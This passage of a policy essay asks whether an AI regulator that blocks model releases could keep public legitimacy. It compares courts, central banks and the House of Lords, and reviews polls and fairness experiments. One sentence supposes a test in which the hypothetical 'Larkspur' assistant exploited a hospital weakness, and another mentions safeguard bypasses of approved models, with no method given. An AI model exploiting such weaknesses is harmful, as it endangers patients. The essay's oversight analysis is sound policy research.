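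Matthew Levendusky and colleagues were less hopeful in *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?* (2024). They used 18 national surveys going back to 2005 and surveyed the same voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin up to eight times between 2020 and 2023, starting with about 1,200 in each state. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which led the research, reports in *‘Politicians in Robes’* that trust in the Court fell from 68 per cent in 2019 to 46 per cent in 2022. Democrats and Republicans had differed little in their view of the Court's legitimacy for most of two decades, but they split sharply in 2022 and remained split a year later. Democrats had become more willing to reduce the Court's power and independence.

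Levendusky and colleagues also concluded that support for democratic values no longer protected the Court as it once had. This finding and Gibson's could both be right, although they seem to conflict. People who care about the rule of law may still be more loyal to the Court than people who don't, even if both groups are less loyal than they were.

*Dobbs* can't account for the whole decline. Sixty-five per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the Court in April 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026). The accompanying chart shows that share falling to 54 per cent by January 2022 and 48 per cent by August. So 11 of the 17 points were lost before a draft leaked in May and the Court issued the ruling itself in June.

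It is worrying for an AI regulator that a court with more than two centuries of history could lose so much loyalty within two years. Blocking a chatbot would probably provoke less moral anger than a ruling on abortion. But a new regulator would start with less loyalty than the court had, and it is unclear which of people's settled values would help rebuild it.

Some of the Court's support may also depend on people not watching it closely. *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022) found that many Americans underestimated how conservative the Court had become, and that this made them less likely to support changing it. A body that blocks AI deployments can't rely on the same inattention when it cuts off an assistant people use every day, because they will notice.

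### Low approval and continued obedience

The Court's ratings were worse still in 2026. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) put approval at 33 per cent in July, the lowest since the company began asking in 2000. Most of the latest fall came from Republicans, whose approval dropped from 79 per cent the previous September to 58 per cent after the Court ruled against President Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship. Approval among Democrats was 12 per cent. Overall approval was 34 per cent by September, according to *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Gallup's *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings* (Jones, 2026) reported that trust in the federal courts as a whole was also at or near a record low.

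Other pollsters found more support than Gallup did. Marquette Law School (2026) interviewed 1,076 adults in late July and found that 47 per cent approved of the Court's work. The 14-point gap between two national polls in the same month is too large to be sampling error. Gallup also recorded people with no opinion, while Marquette's approve and disapprove answers add up to 100 per cent, but excluding the people with no opinion would raise Gallup's figure only to about 35 per cent. Anyone who tied a regulator's powers to its approval rating would have to choose which poll to use.

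Majorities in the Marquette survey favoured 11 of the 13 recent rulings it covered, but 53 per cent of respondents disapproved of the Court. People evidently don't judge an institution by adding up its decisions. Many may judge the Court by the two or three rulings they remember, or by the party of the presidents who appointed the justices. A regulator could therefore make many popular decisions and still have a bad reputation.

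City Journal's *Don't Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* (2026) argues that the Court's low ratings reflect partisan division and a general loss of faith in institutions, rather than a loss of legitimacy specific to the Court. In a separate Gallup survey, 27 per cent of people had confidence in the Court, the same as the average for 14 major institutions and three times the figure for Congress. The article also argues that polls are a poor test of a body whose job includes defying majorities. This is right about legitimacy in the moral sense, which no poll can measure, but less convincing about perceived legitimacy, because Gibson's measure also fell and his questions don't ask about approval.

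The strongest evidence that Americans remain loyal to the Supreme Court is their belief that a president must obey its orders. In autumn 2025, more than 75 per cent of Republicans, independents and Democrats alike said this, although Americans were evenly divided over the Court's work (Marquette Law School, 2025). Many people who disliked the Court still wanted the government to comply with it. An AI regulator would need this kind of support most, but it should not assume that the public's support for obeying courts will extend to it.

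### Central banks after the inflation of 2021 to 2023

Central banks get their independence from legislatures, so they resemble an AI regulator more closely than a constitutional court does. The British government sets the Bank of England's 2 per cent inflation target. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why this happened and what the Bank will do about it.

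The system faced its hardest test in October 2022, when British inflation reached 11.1 per cent. The Bank of England raised its interest rate at 14 consecutive meetings, from 0.1 per cent in December 2021 to 5.25 per cent in August 2023, so people were paying higher prices and higher mortgage bills at the same time. The Bank surveys public attitudes every quarter and subtracts the share of people dissatisfied with its work from the share satisfied. This balance had never been negative before 2022. In August 2023 it was minus 21 points, the lowest since the survey began in 1999. It improved as inflation fell, and inflation was back at 2 per cent in May 2024.

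Americans also lost confidence in Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve. In 2020, 58 per cent told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in him. By April 2023 the figure was 36 per cent, at that point the lowest Gallup had recorded for any chair. Gallup asked about Powell himself, so the answers are only a rough measure of loyalty to the institution.

Central banks may have escaped some of the blame for inflation. In *People's Understanding of Inflation* (2024), Alberto Binetti, Francesco Nuzzi and Stefanie Stantcheva reported that Americans mainly attributed it to government actions, such as spending on foreign aid and wars, and to higher production costs. If a company publicised an AI regulator's decision to block a deployment, the regulator couldn't count on others sharing the blame.

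None of these legislatures took over setting interest rates. British law lets the government give the Bank orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but an order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used this power, even in 2022. Other countries made changes but left their central banks independent. In 2023 New Zealand's parliament removed the employment goal it had given the Reserve Bank five years earlier, so that the bank could concentrate on inflation. Australia's government chose not to reappoint Philip Lowe, the central bank governor who had said rates were unlikely to rise before 2024 and then began raising them in May 2022.

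Central banks can therefore lose majority approval for a year or two and keep their powers, at least if prices then come under control. It's less clear whether they would have kept them if inflation had stayed at 11 per cent. The banks could also point to falling official inflation figures, which gave politicians a reason to wait.

The American public seems to see the Federal Reserve as a special case. In Marquette's July poll, 70 per cent favoured the ruling that kept the president from removing a member of the Federal Reserve, while only 51 per cent opposed the ruling that let him remove the heads of other independent agencies. The comparison is imperfect because the questions concerned different cases and 37 per cent of people had heard nothing about the second ruling. But if the difference is real, an AI commission would probably get the weaker support given to the other agencies.

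### What an AI regulator could show instead

An AI regulator can't publish a monthly figure for disasters prevented. Independent retests of its decisions would interest few people outside the field, but the regulator could make its record visible in other ways.

One method is to make predictions that outsiders can check. Suppose the Model Safety Commission approves 100 model releases over three years, each time announcing a 10 per cent chance that somebody will publish a reliable way round the model's safeguards within 90 days. If its estimates are accurate and the cases are independent, this should happen about 10 times, and usually between 4 and 16. If it happens 40 times, outsiders can tell, without waiting for a catastrophe, that the commission was overconfident.

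Predictions about approved models don't show that the commission was right to block others, but it could release its evidence against the blocked models once it was safe. In the Larkspur case, it could publish a recording of the test after hospitals had repaired the weakness that the assistant exploited. People could then see a simulation of the kind of attack the block was meant to prevent. The Federal Reserve does something similar when it publishes full transcripts of its interest rate meetings five years later. A fixed timetable would matter, because a regulator that chose what to release could publish its successes and withhold its mistakes.

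The commission could also adopt the governor's practice of writing open letters. It would have to write to the legislature whenever a model it had approved caused a kind of harm it had tested for, or whenever a retest contradicted its decision to block a model. These letters would be embarrassing, and some would lower its public approval, but central bankers have written many such letters and kept their jobs.

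Even with all this, people would be judging the AI regulator on its skill and honesty, whereas they can judge a central bank on whether it achieves the result it was created to achieve. The regulator would probably earn less loyalty than a central bank, so lawmakers would be unwise to give it as much independence.

### A chamber that can only delay

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, can restrain a majority by delaying bills, a much smaller power than a veto. Most of its members are appointed for life. Until 1911 it could veto any bill from the elected House of Commons. The Parliament Act of that year let it delay most bills for only about two years, and a second act in 1949 cut this to about one. If the Commons passes the same bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between the first main debate and the final vote, the bill can become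 law without the Lords' consent. The Lords can delay bills about taxes and spending for only a month.

The Commons has forced only seven acts through in this way since 1911, most recently the ban on hunting with dogs in 2004. Usually one side gives in. Meg Russell and Maria Sciara, in *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (2008), found that governments had largely accepted about four in ten of their defeats in the Lords since 1999.

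In June 2008, for example, the Commons voted by 315 to 306 to let the police hold terrorism suspects for 42 days without charge. Polls suggested that most of the public agreed. In October the Lords rejected the measure by 309 votes to 118. The government could have brought it back the next year, but it had only just won the Commons vote and didn't want to repeat the fight, so it dropped the plan. A more determined majority would have overridden the Lords. Dahl similarly found that the US Supreme Court is most successful against majorities that are weak or temporary.

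The Lords' delaying power is easier to reconcile with democracy than a veto, because the elected chamber wins in the end if it persists. The Lords can therefore defy a majority without claiming public support. An AI regulator could have a similar power if each block expired on a fixed date and only the legislature could extend it. The *FRONTIER Act* would instead let the commerce secretary keep renewing a final order without going back to Congress.

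A British government that wants its bill has to act again after the delay, whereas a company would only have to wait. If Congress were deadlocked when a block expired, a dangerous model would go on sale without anyone deciding to allow it. A year's delay would also harm a developer much more than a government, so a few months would be a more reasonable limit, with one extension if the regulator found new evidence.

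As an exception, the Parliament Acts left the Lords a full veto over any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, because postponing an election would take away voters' means of correcting the government. A similar exception would suit AI well, because the release of a downloadable model is also hard to correct. Lawmakers could let a block on such a release last until they voted to lift it, and put a time limit on blocks of models that run on the company's own computers, because the company can switch those models off later.

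### The bodies compared

The United States has no independent AI regulator with a general power to block releases, so the last column uses the commerce secretary's proposed powers under the FRONTIER Act.

| | US Supreme Court | Bank of England's interest rate committee | House of Lords | Commerce secretary, FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President nominates, Senate confirms | Mostly by the monarch on ministers' advice, or by the finance minister | Mostly by the monarch, on the prime minister's advice | President nominates, Senate confirms |
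| Removal | Impeachment | Only on narrow grounds, such as unfitness | Expulsion by the House for serious misconduct, among other grounds | President, at any time |
| Trigger for a decision | A case that somebody brings | Scheduled meetings, about eight a year | A bill from the Commons | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Duty to give reasons | By custom, written opinions in argued cases; emergency orders often have none | Published minutes, and an open letter when inflation is well off target | Public debate, but members need not explain their votes | Written findings for a final order; no duty to publish a provisional one |
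| Override | Constitutional amendment, or an ordinary statute if the ruling only interprets one | Ordinary statute, or a temporary government order in extreme circumstances | The Commons passes the bill again about a year later | The secretary, a federal court after a final order, or an ordinary statute |

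## Does the public want a power to block, and in whose hands?

Most Americans and Britons tell pollsters that the government should be able to stop a dangerous AI system, but they are much less sure whom to trust with the decision.

### Support for the power

For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". The survey ran on 18 and 19 June, while the order against Fable 5 was in force. About 80 per cent supported the power, including 45 per cent who supported it strongly, and 19 per cent opposed it. Support ranged from 77 per cent among people aged 30 to 49 to 84 per cent among those aged 65 or over. Two milder measures were more popular. Eighty-nine per cent wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems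 before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

Britons seem at least as keen. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel for the former's *How do people feel about AI?* (March 2025). Eighty-eight per cent said it was important that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product judged to pose a risk of serious harm, and very few answered "don't know". The Ada Lovelace Institute polled another 1,928 adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89 per cent of them backed a power to halt the use of tools found to cause harm, and 85 per cent a power to remove them from public access. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, 78 per cent wanted the AI Security Institute (the British government's testing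 body) or something like it to have real powers to make AI systems safe.

Support for oversight was high well before the events of 2026. A survey that began in spring 2024 asked 24,493 people in 11 rich countries about an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. A majority in every country favoured one, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in the United Kingdom, according to Social Europe (2026). In the United States, 65 per cent of adults said in February and March 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 68 per cent in June and July, a rise too small to be statistically reliable, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026).

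American polls in October found much the same. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats, said the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 per cent of American voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In a poll of more than 2,500 people for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, majorities of both parties said the federal government was doing too little, according to a Czech news report, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. But these questions were about regulation in general, and someone could want more of it without wanting anybody to be able to take a model off the market.

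### Whom people trust to use it

Respondents in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) were less certain about disputes between the government and AI companies. Forty-nine per cent said the government should generally have the final say on safety, 16 per cent said the companies should, and 35 per cent weren't sure. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30 per cent chose the US government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation, presumably the dispute over Fable 5.

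Between 10 and 30 per cent of people both backed the power to block and trusted the government to judge a model. The published results don't give the exact share, but 80 per cent backed the power and 30 per cent trusted the government. The share would be 30 per cent if everyone who trusted the government also backed the power, and 10 per cent if the 20 per cent who did not back the power all trusted the government.

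The share of the public who both support the power and trust the government to judge a model is probably in the upper part of that range. If trust made no difference to support, 80 per cent of the 30 per cent who trust the government would have backed the power, or 24 per cent of the public. People who trust the government to judge a model are, if anything, likely to be more supportive than others of giving it the power.

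It follows that between 50 and 70 per cent of American adults backed the power without saying that they trusted the government more than the company to judge the model. Because so many people had no opinion, most of these supporters may not have distrusted the government. About 68 per cent of those who chose a side chose the government, though some could have expected both to do badly and picked the one that seemed less bad. If these figures are a guide, a new regulator would start with many supporters who had no view of its judgement, and the first company it blocked would try to persuade them that the regulator's judgement was poor.

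The answers about the final say are harder to explain. At least 31 per cent of adults (80 minus 49) supported a federal power to block but did not say that the government should generally have the final say. Yet a government that can block a release over a company's objections has the final say about that release. This may be partly because Verasight recorded "not sure" answers to the question about the final say but none to the question about blocking. Some of the 80 per cent probably had no firm opinion but had to pick a side.

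"The federal government" could also mean a president's appointee, a commission or a judge. People seem to favour someone more independent when a pollster offers that option. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey that asked who should test AI systems before release. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent each company. That supports having outsiders do the testing, but it doesn't show who the public thinks should decide whether to block a system after the tests.

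In the 2024 survey, 58 per cent of Britons said an independent regulator should be among those most responsible for the safe use of AI, and the same share named the companies developing it. People aged 18 to 44 leaned towards the companies, while those over 55 leaned towards a regulator. In the United States, by contrast, Verasight found that adults under 30 were the age group most likely to give the government the final say (58 per cent).

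Parker reported that 84 per cent of Britons in the late 2025 poll were concerned that their government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

### "None of the above"

For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and offered them a wider choice of institutions. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent chose 6 or more, and 48 per cent chose 10.

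Then they asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Each person could pick one answer from the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, no oversight and "none of the above". The most common choice was "none of the above". Among the people who picked an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

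Sargent and colleagues treated "none of the above" answers as no opinion. That is plausible, since few people can have thought about the question before, but some respondents may have meant it literally and distrusted every institution on the list. A new regulator might win over people who had no opinion by explaining its decisions well, but people who had already rejected every institution would be harder to persuade. A separate "don't know" option would have made it possible to distinguish the two groups.

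The survey also provides little evidence about who the public thinks should be able to block an AI system, because it asked who should manage and operate one, which means running it. Most people are happy for airlines to fly aircraft and want someone else to be able to ground them. Similarly, a respondent who chose private firms might have wanted the government to be able to stop those firms. Sargent and colleagues presented the answers as preferences about oversight, which goes beyond what they asked. The answer options also didn't include an independent regulator, probably the most obvious candidate for a blocking power.

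### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested what people care about using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between whole proposals whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three about workplaces, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could average over all the pairs to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a proposal.

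Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. Since one proposal in each pair had to win, safety proposals won about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent. The preference was somewhat stronger than this, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57 per cent, the safety proposal must have won roughly 60 per cent of the time to produce a 12-point gap overall.

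The preference for governments over firms was only about a quarter as large. By the same arithmetic, when a government's proposal competed with one from technology firms, the government's won about 53 per cent of the time. An average so close to 50 can hide strong preferences that cancel out, and the countries did differ:

| | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
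|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but the result could be chance | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

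Lundgren and Tallberg suggested that people turn to private rule-makers where the state is less able to govern complex technology. That might explain the result in Brazil, but their survey company used online panels, which probably miss many poorer people in Brazil, India and South Africa. The weaker preference for safety in China and India fits other surveys. According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, people there are often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons are. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred government rules for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for workplaces.

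The experiment concerned who would develop the rules, so someone who chose technology firms might still want a public body to enforce the firms' rules by blocking products. The experiment is better evidence about which purposes of regulation people favour. They would probably prefer a body that blocked systems to protect them over one that did so to help domestic companies.

It also found that people who trusted their government were no keener on regulating AI than people who didn't. If the same is true of trusting the government to judge a model, the Verasight figures imply that close to 24 per cent of Americans both backed the power and trusted the government.

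### What the questions take for granted

In the Verasight question and both British ones, the danger was taken as established. Hardly anyone would keep a product on sale after agreeing that it was dangerous. In a real dispute the company usually denies the danger, as the makers of Larkspur might. A harder question would be: "Government testers think there is a 5 per cent chance that an assistant could help criminals attack a hospital. The company says they are wrong. Should the government be able to withdraw the assistant while they argue?" Verasight came closest when it asked who should have the final say if companies disagreed, and only 49 per cent chose the government.

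Verasight also didn't say how large the risk was. Some respondents may have been thinking of biological weapons and others of biased answers, and the poll counts them all as supporters of the same power.

People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported that about 60 per cent of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57 per cent of a similar group agreed with the opposite statement. This bias may have raised support in the late 2025 British poll, in which 89 per cent agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they were proved safe, "even if this slows things down". But it can't explain the whole result, because people who agreed with everything would also have agreed that it was important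 to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules, and only 38 per cent did.

Many of these polls have sponsors with a cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants binding AI regulation, and a group that campaigns against child sexual abuse material paid for a poll in which four in five British adults wanted rules to make AI "safe by design" (MLex's *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*). Even an honest sponsor can influence the result by choosing which alternatives the poll offers.

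The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Sixty-three per cent chose the ban when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21 per cent of the same voters chose it when the alternative was compulsory safety measures, which 66 per cent preferred. Both supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore cite this poll in their favour.

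Verasight's question about blocking included no alternative, so it can't show how many of the 80 per cent would rather have something milder. Someone who thinks liability or compulsory testing would be enough could still prefer a federal veto to nothing. Pollsters could find out by making people choose between a veto, liability and compulsory testing.

### Stating the cost

Verasight's question and the British one from 2024 didn't mention any drawback of a block. When other pollsters mentioned one, most people still favoured oversight.

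| Survey | What people supported | Cost mentioned | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Federal power to block a system found to pose a risk | None | 80% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2024 | Power to stop a product that risks serious harm | None | 88% called it important |
| Parker, late 2025 | No rollout until products are proved safe | Slower progress | 89% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security | Slower development | 80% |
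| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government safety testing before release | Slower development, too much government influence | 59% |

The AI Policy Institute's figures look much lower than Verasight's, perhaps partly because it let people say they weren't sure. Without those people, 77 per cent supported the formal review and 72 per cent the testing, fairly close to Verasight's 80. The institute's questions included the arguments on both sides, so these similar results may mean that reading the arguments against oversight changed few minds, though the samples and the measures differed.

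All of these drawbacks were vague and would mostly affect other people. People asked about "slower innovation" may not think of losing an assistant they use at work, as users of Fable 5 did. The 11-country survey suggests that specific consequences can strongly affect support for regulation. Respondents considered AI that replaced workers and said how strictly governments should regulate it. Support for strict rules was highest when firms made no extra profit from the job losses, lower when they did, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well. Support for a block might also fall if a pollster described a medicine that the blocked model could have helped to find.

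### Falling behind China

Respondents to these surveys gave fear of China, a common argument against slowing AI down, less weight than politicians often do. Verasight found that 25 per cent of Americans were very concerned about the United States falling behind China in AI, while 46 per cent were very concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 69 per cent of voters chose reviewing advanced models before release, while 19 per cent chose helping American companies develop AI quickly to stay ahead of foreign competitors.

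In the Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed, and 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent held both views. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. It had no obvious reason to seek a majority in favour of slower development, which makes the result more convincing.

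When the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, 55 per cent were in favour and 26 per cent were opposed, a smaller majority than for domestic review. In summarising the case against, the institute told respondents that China might continue "developing AI without restrictions" while American companies slowed down. Some of the opposition may have been to foreign influence over American companies, which the institute also mentioned in the question.

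RAND's data suggest that fear of China makes people want Americans to control AI, but doesn't settle whether that should be the government or private firms. People rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI on a ten-point scale. After allowing for age, income and other factors, each extra point raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14 per cent (e^0.135 ≈ 1.14), and the odds of choosing private firms by about 11 per cent.

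None of these questions described a block that would let a Chinese company take the lead. A company fighting a block would probably argue immediately that it would have this effect, so support in a real dispute could be lower than these polls suggest.

### How settled these opinions are

Verasight asked about Anthropic's model about a week after the government's order took effect. Only 51 per cent of respondents had heard of Claude, and 9 per cent had used it in the past month. Unsurprisingly, 56 per cent had no opinion on whom to trust. The Annenberg Public Policy Center likewise found in early 2026 that a third of Americans weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should lead in regulating AI.

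The centre interviewed most of its panel twice, about four months apart. People's first and second answers about AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For opinions about new data centres near their homes, the correlation was 0.55. Opposition to those data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the interviews, which shows how fast opinion can move once an AI issue becomes a local argument.

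Opinion about a block might also change once people associated it with a particular politician. In June, Verasight asked respondents about a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 64 per cent among the half who were told that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 69 per cent among the half who were told only that "a Senator" had. The difference could be due to chance, and Sanders may be less divisive than a president. But Verasight's question about blocking mentioned only "the federal government", and in a real case most people would know which president was in charge of it.

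## Do people accept decisions they dislike from bodies they did not elect?

A regulator that blocks a popular AI system can still give the system's users a fair procedure. Many psychologists and political theorists think this should make people more willing to accept the decision. Experiments suggest that it helps a little, but much less than getting the result they want does.

### Why a fair procedure might win acceptance

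The psychologist Tom Tyler set out the best-known version of this theory in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. People who believed that the police and courts deserved obedience were more likely to keep everyday laws, such as those on speeding and parking, and this belief mattered more than the fear of getting caught. That belief depended more on whether they thought officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had won their cases. They wanted a chance to explain their side, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment and signs that the official meant well.

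If Tyler is right, the Model Safety Commission could keep the cooperation of many people who opposed its block on Larkspur. It would have to hear the company and the users before deciding, apply the same test to every company's models, and answer objections seriously.

Tyler's theory predicts when people will see authority as legitimate. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a moral argument about when it is legitimate. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Elections alone don't prevent this, because a majority can also use power arbitrarily. People must also be able to contest public decisions. For that, officials must give reasons that others can dispute, and there must be a channel for complaints and an impartial forum to hear them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he added the test that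 people should be able to regard a decision that goes against them as "tough luck" and not as the work of someone else's will.

Pettit is willing to let appointees make some decisions that politicians would handle badly, and he doesn't think everyone who objects should win. In his view, the Larkspur block could be legitimate even if most users never accepted it, as long as they and the company had a real chance to overturn it.

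Scholars of the European Union had long distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and elections, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how competent, accountable and open officials are, and whether they listen to the people affected. She thought good results could partly make up for weak participation, and the reverse, but good throughput couldn't make up for a lack of either. Bad throughput, such as corruption or secrecy, could damage both. An AI regulator with a sound statute and able testers could therefore lose its standing through careless procedure, but couldn't gain standing through careful procedure alone.

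### Twenty-eight experiments in Sweden

Most of the evidence for Tyler's theory can't separate the effect of a fair procedure from the effect of a welcome result. People who like a decision may call the procedure fair for that reason, so surveys can find a link between perceived fairness and acceptance even if the procedure had no effect. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 described experiments that changed the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

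They ran 27 experiments of their own, mostly on high school students, and a 28th on a random sample of Swedish adults. In 18 of the first 27, people said whether they favoured a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and then read who had made the decision and what it was. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, which they could give to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Everyone then rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

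Four of the experiments show the range of results. The effects are on a scale from 0 (no willingness to accept the decision) to 1 (full willingness).

| Fairer procedure and its alternative | People | Effect of the fairer procedure | Effect of getting the result they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of expert officials, on religious symbols | 312 adults at a railway station | 0.10 | 0.40 |
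| Experts who let people speak first instead of experts who didn't, on the class's money | 118 students | 0.02, which could be chance | 0.18 |
| Neutral organiser instead of one who made the class vote again, on the class's money | 210 students | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Referendum instead of an elected council, on a local ban on begging | 1,001 adults | 0.02, which could be chance | 0.42 |

The first experiment shows why the effect of procedure is so small. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts raised people's rating of the procedure's fairness by 0.285. Each additional point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.378 more acceptance, so the referendum added only about 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.11 to acceptance through perceived fairness, and a tiny effect in the other direction brought the total to 0.10. Getting the result they wanted raised people's acceptance by 0.32 directly,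 and by another 0.07 because it made them rate the same procedure as fairer.

Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice that of the procedure, but their figures imply a wider gap. Across the first 27 experiments, some of which share participants, the unweighted average effect is about 0.04 for procedure and 0.33 for outcome. On the seven-point scale participants used, those effects are about a quarter of a point and two points.

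The second experiment in the table is the most discouraging for an AI regulator, because it is the closest to a public hearing. Students who could discuss the options before an expert decided thought the process was fairer, but they were no more willing to accept the result. The third is more encouraging. One of the largest effects of procedure came when the organiser had openly favoured the losing side and forced a second vote. A regulator that changed its test after a model had passed would be doing something similar, and could expect people to be less willing to accept its decision.

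Whether elected representatives or experts made a decision rarely affected how readily people accepted it. In another experiment, students thought the process was fairer when they read that election turnout had been high, but they weren't reliably more willing to accept the outcome. So a stronger mandate or greater expertise seems unlikely to win over many opponents of a particular decision to block a deployment, even if it strengthens the regulator's right to make that decision.

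Tyler's defenders have two good replies to these results. First, the experiments measured acceptance of only one decision, and Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust over many years, which would make those procedures a source of diffuse support. Second, the gap between winners and losers doesn't show that the losers would have disobeyed, since they may have complained but still complied.

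Tyler's theory may also apply better to the company than to the users. Most research on procedural fairness concerns decisions about individuals, such as a refused building permit, where the person meets the official and can argue. A block on Larkspur is that kind of decision for the company that built it, but for several million users it is more like a new tax, which affects everyone at once and which hardly anyone discusses with the official responsible. A regulator might therefore hold a hearing that convinces the company's lawyers they lost fairly but has no effect on public opinion.

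Listening to the public and explaining decisions might win a body more acceptance than following majority opinion. Esaiasson found this pattern in a survey experiment and a case study of politicians. But it held only for people who believed the politicians had paid attention, and people whose side had lost seldom believed that. If a body blocked an AI model, the company behind the model would encourage the same doubt.

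There is less evidence about appeals, which matter most to Pettit. Researchers have concentrated on what happens before a decision, as de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) point out in *It's Not Over When It's Over*. Yet an appeal could make more difference to a company than an early hearing, because by then the company knows the reasons for the decision and can answer them.

### Experiments on European regulators

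In *A widening authority–legitimacy gap in EU regulatory governance* (2023), Dovilė Rimkutė and Honorata Mazepus tested reactions to regulators directly. They invited 7,649 Dutch local councillors to take part in an experiment in late 2021, and 812 did. The councillors imagined a new pandemic in which the European Medicines Agency had approved a vaccine. Some read only that. Others also read about the scientific committees behind the approval, and some of these then learned that national politicians advised against the vaccine or that most local citizens didn't trust it.

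None of this made a reliable difference. On a seven-point scale of perceived legitimacy and willingness to follow the agency, the four groups averaged between 5.9 and 6.2. Councillors who had just read that their voters distrusted the agency's assessment had the highest average.

The experiment does not establish that an expert regulator can ignore public opposition. The respondents were politicians who strongly favoured vaccination, and their scores started so close to the top of the scale that scientific detail had little room to raise them. The agency also approved a product they were likely to want. The experiment tested whether these councillors would stand by an agency they agreed with when others objected, but an agency that blocks an AI deployment would often need support from people who disagree with it.

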